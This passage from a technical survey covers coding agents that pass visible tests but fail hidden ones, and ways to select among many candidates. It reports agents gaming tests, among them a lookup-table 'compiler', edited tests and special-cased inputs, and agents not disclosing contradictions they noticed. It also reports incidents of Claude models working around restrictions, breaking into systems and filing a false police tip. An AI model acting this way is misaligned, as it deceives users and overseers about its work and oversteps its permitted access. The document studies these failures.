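- **Task length.** The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length was still a weak predictor, with an R² of 0.21.
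- **Effort.** More search didn't close the gap. For agents based on Codex (here OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model) and Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often widened.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a stronger effect of effort. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26 points after ten steps to 58 after a hundred. Some of this gap may not come from gaming, because a program can run faster on its own without making the whole model train much faster.

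The same caution applies to SpecBench, where Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. An agent that builds whatever the next test requires can easily produce such a program without trying to cheat.

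Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but raised it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

The compiler task also produced the clearest exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure, AIDE, chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. A random pick between the two would have submitted the real compiler half the time.

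### Telling gaming from ordinary bugs

Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of gaming. They gave models problems from HumanEval and from LeetCodeDataset, a set of harder algorithm problems, and showed up to three tests for each problem while hiding the rest. A second model then read the programs that passed the visible tests and flagged those that copied values from the tests or returned fixed answers that would pass them.

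One unflagged program had to add up periods of time without counting overlaps twice. It handled overlaps incorrectly, but none of the three visible tests included an overlap. Khalifa and colleagues count this as an ordinary bug, since the program makes a real attempt at the problem and contains nothing taken from the tests.

They also found that training can greatly increase the rate of gaming. They first trained models on another model's solutions to Countdown puzzles, where the solver could cheat by editing the test file or the puzzle. About 1.2% of those solutions involved cheating. They then rewarded the models for passing the tests on new puzzles. By the end, one model cheated on over 96% of the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, cheating stayed near zero.

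The gaming carried over to ordinary programming. Among HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests, the share flagged as gaming rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. On LeetCodeDataset, the share was 10% to 14% after training. These rates are approximate, because the flagging model agreed with human reviewers on only 75% to 97% of programs, depending on the model and dataset. They also come from small models that the researchers had deliberately exposed to cheating, so they show how gaming can spread but don't measure how common it is.

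Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, sorted failures in a similar way for three coding agents of that time. They used hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and reviewed suspicious programs by hand. On problems with sound tests, the agents submitted 435 programs, of which only nine passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones:

| What the program did | Number |
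|---|---|
| Made an honest attempt | 4 |
| Used a shortcut that works on many inputs but isn't a general solution | 3 |
| Contained answers to specific tests | 2 |

Each of the honest programs failed just one hidden test. Three other programs used shortcuts that also passed the hidden tests, because those tests were too similar to the visible ones. Hidden tests can therefore make an honest program look gamed and miss a program that uses a shortcut instead of solving the real problem.

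### Tasks with no honest solution

Some benchmarks avoid this uncertainty by using tasks that no program can pass while following the task description. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified so that they contradict the description. In a "one-off" task, one test requires a wrong answer. In a "conflicting" task, two tests require different answers to the same question. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, so any pass means that the agent broke that instruction. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

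Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or that counted how often a function had been called so it could return different results for the same input. GPT-5 created a value that was treated as equal to any text the test compared it with.

This method works only if the tasks really are impossible. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because either the developers' original fix or an empty patch passed them. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a stricter method. It translates the description and the tests separately into formal statements, then looks for a computer-checked proof that no program can satisfy both, though the proof is only as reliable as the translations.

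Two studies from autumn 2026 report how often recent models write code to pass the visible tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simple tasks, such as checking for palindromes, each with four correct tests and one wrong one.

| Model | Gamed in Ghosh's test | Gamed in Ozer and Nti's test |
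|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |

Sonnet 5.5 gamed 43% of the tasks in one study and none in the other, so a model's rate of gaming is not fixed. Small changes in wording can have very large effects. Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" to Sonnet's instructions, and the number of gamed tasks fell from 22 out of 60 to one. Adding "This session is recorded" instead reduced it to six. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a sentence saying that the description takes priority over the tests eliminated gaming in all 280 attempts by seven models. Zhong and colleagues changed GPT-5's instructions and reduced its rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%.

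Some of the gaming may therefore be a response to unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the description, but also that a task is accepted when all its tests pass, so an agent could reasonably wonder which mattered more. That doesn't excuse keeping quiet about the problem. The GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models recognized the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it in their reports only 27% of the time.

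Even the low rates matter for a system that draws many candidates. If Opus 5.5 had a 5.6% chance of gaming the tests on every attempt at an impossible task, a hundred attempts would produce at least one gamed program 99.7% of the time. The selector would then submit a gamed program, because no other kind would pass. The real risk is probably lower on most tasks and higher on a few, because some contradictions are easier to exploit than others.

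### Does gaming increase on harder tasks?

The calculation with 0.5% gamed programs assumes that gaming doesn't become more or less common when honest solutions become rarer. The evidence on this is mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt gaming on harder tasks. In EvilGenie, Codex hardcoded the answers to specific tests on one of the 145 problems with sound tests, but on four of the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers.

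Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on SWE-bench, where models gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. This may be because a gamed program still has to pass all the other tests, which takes real work on a hard task. If so, gaming and honest solutions both become rarer as tasks get harder, and the gamed share of passing programs rises more slowly than in the table above. It would still rise quickly on tasks where a lookup table can replace the whole program.

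The rate at which agents game ordinary benchmarks has both risen and fallen as models have improved. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to examine agents' successful runs on five benchmarks. They counted a task as gamed if any successful run on it deliberately exploited the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, the share rose from 24% of passed tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

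A rate like this counts only the tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out when the model stops gaming it and can't solve it otherwise. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had gamed 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%, so most of the fall did not come from tasks dropping out. The test settings also differed between models, which makes the trend less certain.

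Many of the exploits Luo and colleagues found involved reading the developers' solution in the project's version history. A copied solution passes the hidden tests too, so comparing visible and hidden results wouldn't reveal the copying.

Careful prompt and task design probably helps too. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well models choose research experiments, found no gaming in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. It attributes this partly to prompts and tasks designed to prevent gaming.

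### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate honest mistakes, selection and gaming by having one generator write two pools of programs for the same tasks, one with access to the visible tests and one without. From each pool, they would take one program at random and another that the selector chose using the visible tests.

Suppose 10% of the programs in each pool are correct and 5% contain an honest mistake that the visible tests miss. Suppose also that showing the generator the tests turns another 5% from failing programs into gamed ones. With large pools and an accurate hidden grader, the results would be:

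| Program | Passes visible tests | Passes hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the tests, random | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Written without the tests, selected | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| Written with the tests, random | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Written with the tests, selected | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Honest mistakes alone cause the 5-point gap. Selection raises it to 33 points without any gaming, because a third of the passing programs contain one of these mistakes. Gaming adds 5 points to the gap for a random program but 17 points for a selected one.

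Real results would be harder to interpret because tests also contain useful information. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five small models 148 difficult programming tasks and showed them none, half or all of the tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

| Tests in view | Programs that passed all tests, lowest to highest model |
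|---|---|
| None | 16% to 24% |
| Half | 29% to 43% |
| All | 37% to 55% |

Models that saw half of the tests had to write programs that also passed the other half, so copying the visible answers wasn't enough. Much of that improvement probably came from learning what the task required, such as the exact output format. Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference to these rates.

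The experiment should therefore compare hidden pass rates as well as gaps. If seeing the tests raises the hidden pass rate, some of the information was useful. If it raises only the visible pass rate, the programs fit the tests without solving more of the problem. Someone would still have to read the programs to find out whether the generator gamed the tests or just fixed the errors that the tests revealed.

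Agents that run the tests while they work also complicate the comparison. An agent that tries ten versions and submits the one that passes has already made a selection, even if the researchers then pick its program at random. A clean comparison would need a generator that writes each program in one go or runs only tests it wrote itself.

Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Zhong and colleagues compared agents with and without access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. SpecBench's agents always saw the visible tests, but Zhao and colleagues varied how the system chose among versions. With Codex, the gap was largest when the system kept the version with the best visible score. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points whether the system kept the best version or the last one.

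Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it failed to reject. AIDE's agents, which could see the visible tests as they worked, had a median gap of 55 points on the same task. That difference can't be attributed to seeing the tests alone, because far more work went into the supervised compiler, and about half of the hidden tests came from a public collection that the compiler's developers had used.

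## Deploying agents that generate many candidates and submit a few

A programming contest has a grader that identifies the correct program, so a system that submits ten programs solves the problem if one passes, even if it couldn't predict which one. Someone who asks an agent for a program usually has no such grader, so if the agent returns ten programs and one works, the user still has to find it.

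Pass@k can therefore make a system look far more useful than it is. In the earlier example, where a check accepted 2% of wrong programs and one candidate in a hundred was correct, at least one of ten submissions was correct about 98% of the time, but a user who picked one of the ten at random would get a correct program only about 34% of the time.

Pass@k fits ordinary use when the user can act as the grader. A mathematician with a proof checker can check a hundred proofs and keep any that pass. A maintainer willing to read three patches can benefit from getting three, if reading them shows which one is right. Other users need to know the system's *selected accuracy*, how often the one answer it chooses is correct.

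### Success on every try

People often need an agent to do the same kind of job correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with pass^k, the probability that all k tries are correct. The estimate mirrors the one for pass@k. If c of n tries are correct,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

A model that gets a question right on five tries out of six has an estimated pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of only 33%.

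Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The strictest measure required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, and the same five models averaged 86% on it. The table shows one of these five and two weaker models.

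| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at a question | 97.8% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| All four tries at a question | 97.5% | 87.8% | 81.7% |
| At least one of 16 tries in a group | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| All 16 tries in a group | 92.4% | 63.0% | 56.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie when any success counts, but they are 36 points apart when every try has to succeed.

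If each of Astra's tries had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, all 16 would succeed only about 70% of the time. The actual figure is higher because most of its errors fall on a few questions it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from questions with mixed results. Voting among several answers could correct many of the mixed results, but it can't help where every answer is wrong.

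Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use. People working alone also made mistakes, answering the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time. The researchers didn't test whether people are consistent across repeated tries.

### When to submit nothing

An agent that isn't sure of its answer can decline to give one. Suppose a correct answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one costs c, and no answer is worth zero. If the selected answer is correct with probability r, submitting it is worth rb − (1 − r)c on average. This is positive when

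r > c / (b + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, the agent should submit when its answer is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is four times the reward, it should submit only when the chance of being correct is above 80%. If the penalty is 99 times the reward, the threshold is 99%.

Submitting nothing can also cause a loss, for example when someone then has to do the work by hand. If that loss is d, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(b + c), which is 60% when b = 1, c = 4 and d = 1.

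Under this rule, the system may have to submit nothing on a hard task, however many candidates it draws. If it has only a pass-or-fail check, its precision can't exceed r at any N, and r is about 34% on the easier of the two earlier tasks and 0.5% on the harder one. Both are far below the 80% required when c = 4b, so the system should submit nothing on either task. This is why Stroebl and colleagues found that few attempts, or none, were best when errors were heavily penalized.

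In odds, using the symbols from Iyengar's formula, the system should submit when

p/(1 − p) × t/f > c/b

If the check accepts every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, and c = 4b, the generator has to solve the task more than 7.4% of the time to meet the condition. A better check lowers this threshold. On the harder task, where one candidate in 10,000 is correct, the check would have to accept no more than about one in 40,000 wrong programs.

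More candidates can still help the system decide whether to submit, because they give a better estimate of how many pass the check. When the generator solves a task 7.4% of the time, about 9.3% of its candidates pass this check, so the system should submit only if the pass rate is higher than that. On the easier task, about 3% pass. A thousand candidates would clearly show that this rate is too low. With only ten, at least one would pass about a quarter of the time, which would put the estimated rate at 10% or more and lead the system to submit when it shouldn't.

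This works only if the developer knows f for the task. If the tests accept 30% of wrong programs, about 30% of candidates will pass even when none is correct, and the system will submit a wrong one. Programs written just to pass the visible tests cause the same problem.

The decision to submit also has to be made task by task. Suppose the selected answer is correct 95% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, and that a correct submission earns b = 1 point while a wrong one loses c = 4. Always submitting loses 1.5 points per task on average. A developer who looked only at the overall accuracy of 50% would therefore never submit, and would score zero. Submitting only on the easier half gains 0.375 points per task, averaged over all tasks.

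### Setting N from examples with known quality

For checks that give a score, Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the turning point beyond which more candidates make the winner worse. It needs a sample of responses that have both the check's score and a true grade. From these it estimates r(u), the average true quality at score rank u, and solves for the N at which the winner's expected quality stops rising:

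∫ r(u) × (1 + N ln u) × u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In the earlier example where flawed programs dominated the top 0.1% of scores, this gives an N of about 46. The winner is then correct 28.6% of the time, compared with 5% when N is ten thousand.

The estimate can be wrong because the sample may miss rare programs. If the developer grades 500 programs, there is about a 61% chance that none of them comes from the top 0.1%. The estimated curve would then keep rising with N, and the developer would wrongly conclude that ten thousand candidates are better than 46.

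HedgeTune also assumes that the curve has only one turning point. In the earlier example where the curve turned twice, HedgeTune could choose the small peak near N = 2, even though a very large N does much better.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. The number of candidates is then fixed, and HedgeTune sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. If higher scores always mean lower quality, the best setting gives every candidate the same chance of being picked.

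In Khalaf and colleagues' tests with trained reward models, the settings HedgeTune chose reached the peak and avoided the later decline. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters and the reward models 44 million, so the tests are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers suggest developers could get the true grades from a stronger, more expensive judge, but HedgeTune would then treat that judge's mistakes as true quality.

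### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Reward models are least reliable on unusual responses, and a large N produces more of them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) therefore lowers the scores of such responses. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network's predictions are usually worse on unusual ones. The selector subtracts λ times the prediction error from the reward and picks the response with the highest result.

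The training uses only questions and the generator's own responses to them, so it needs no correct answers. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, the researchers used responses to GSM8K's training questions and tested the method on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard (a varied set of reasoning tasks). The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer with 512 candidates.

| How the system chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
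|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward after the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Smallest penalty, ignoring the reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, choosing by reward alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer than 512 candidates and then fell as candidates were added. The combined rule at 512 candidates did better than that peak. On the other two sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical-looking response, which suggests that using the reward model made its choices worse overall.

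Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one reported example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that answer to 996th and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. A simple format check might achieve part of this improvement.

A developer also has to choose λ. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, a light penalty gave 72.5% accuracy and a heavier one gave 81.0%. Finding the better setting requires questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labelled data.

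The method is likely to fail when the correct answer is unusual. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, it may get a large penalty for being unfamiliar, much as a frequency threshold discards rare correct answers. The penalty also won't catch a mistake that the generator makes consistently, because the network will have learned to treat it as typical. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalty improves selection in a simplified linear model, but their proof doesn't rule out either failure.

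### Checking parts of an answer

Sometimes no check can judge a whole answer, but the system can verify parts of it. A description of a medical scan may name the type of scan, the body part and the main finding, and each of these is easier to check separately. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to choose among a fixed set of candidates.

The system starts from a majority vote. It lists the claims in the candidates and records which candidates include each claim and which contradict it. It then uses limited resources to check claims, each time choosing the check with the largest expected increase in the best candidate's score relative to the resources required. Suppose nine candidates place an abnormality in the left lung and seven in the right. Checking the side raises the scores of one group and lowers those of the other. Checking whether the image is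 an X-ray is useless if all 16 candidates agree that it is.

When candidates share claims, checking those claims can take far fewer checks than testing whole candidates. If 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six error-free checks, one per claim, identify the correct candidate. Testing whole candidates one at a time takes about 60 checks to reach a 95% chance of finding it. Real candidates rarely cover every combination.

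Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question. It beat the majority vote by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points. On two of the four sets, the margin of error included zero. Compared with choosing the checks at random, the method was clearly better on just one set.

One reason is that the checks were weak. The system weights each kind of check by how well it separates correct candidates from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no information. An AI judge's verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54. At 0.54, a favourable verdict multiplies a candidate's odds by only about 1.2 in the system's scoring. Verdicts on whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72 but used half the budget.

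Many questions also had no correct candidate. On one set, the majority vote failed on 1,333 questions, and all 16 candidates were wrong on 706 of them.

The method requires knowing in advance which claims matter and how reliable each check is. The researchers estimated this reliability on the same questions they used to test the system, so even these small gains may shrink on new questions.

### Damage done before selection

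An agent that sends messages, changes files or uses websites while working on a candidate can cause damage that discarding the candidate doesn't undo. This problem doesn't arise when the candidate is a program that only prints an answer, since the program does no harm if the system discards it.

If one run in 1,000 takes a damaging action and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such action is about 10% with 100 runs and 63% with 1,000, even though the system submits only one result. On the easier task in the earlier example, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raised the success rate of a single submission only from 32% to 34%. That gain is too small to justify the extra runs if they can cause serious damage.

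Runs on the same task may not be independent. If one task in 1,000 leads every run to take the same damaging action, the chance of any damage on a given task is only 0.1%, but when damage does occur, 100 runs would cause it 100 times. The expected number of damaging actions is the same as if each run independently had a 0.1% chance of taking one, and a small submission budget doesn't reduce that number in either case.

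Test runs can affect the outside world too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and doesn't link them to generating many candidates.

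In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

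The rate of such actions depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organizations. At that rate, ten runs would include at least one such action about 90% of the time. By contrast, Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts from other hacking tests found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. Neither figure applies to ordinary tasks, so a developer has to measure the rate for the agent's own work.

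The safest arrangement is to run every candidate in an isolated copy of the environment and apply only the selected candidate's changes. This works for editing code but not for tasks that depend on a real person's reply.

Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Developers should therefore test the isolation itself and keep records of every run, including those whose results they discard.

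### Testing the whole system

To find out how accurate the selected answers are, a developer needs a final test that wasn't used to choose candidates or to set N, λ or the threshold for submitting. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers can't tailor models to them.

The abstention rule helps determine how large the final test should be. Suppose a developer needs selected accuracy above 80% and will release the system only if it gets every test task right. A system that was right only 80% of the time would get 14 independent tasks all right about 4% of the time, so 14 tasks are enough for 95% confidence. A requirement of 99% takes 299 tasks. A test that allows some errors has to be larger. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the agent will face, and the system should be free to submit nothing during the test, as it would in use.

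A final test becomes less reliable each time a developer sees a failure, changes the system and tries again, just as it does when a contestant makes several submissions. If the developer may try up to ten versions, learns only whether each one passed and stops at the first pass, the test needs 24 tasks instead of 14 to keep the same confidence. For the 99% requirement, it needs 528 instead of 299. If the developer saw exact scores, the test would need far more tasks, for the reasons that apply to public leaderboards. A developer should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and log each one, because nobody can calculate the margin of error later without knowing how many there were.

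Iyengar's HumanEval figures suggest that a new generator requires new measurements even if the checks stay the same. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and the penalty for a wrong submission is four times the reward for a correct one. If the tests accept 1.5% of wrong programs, as they did for the weakest model, the system should submit on tasks the generator solves more than about 6% of the time. If they accept 31%, as they did for GPT-4o, it should submit only on tasks the generator solves more than about 55% of the time. A developer who switched from the weakest model to GPT-4o but kept the 6% threshold would submit many programs that the system should withhold.

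The same applies to HedgeTune's choice of N and to the network that recognizes typical responses, because both depend on the old generator's output. Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from its highest level to low, its single-try accuracy fell by only three points, but its success on all 16 tries fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.
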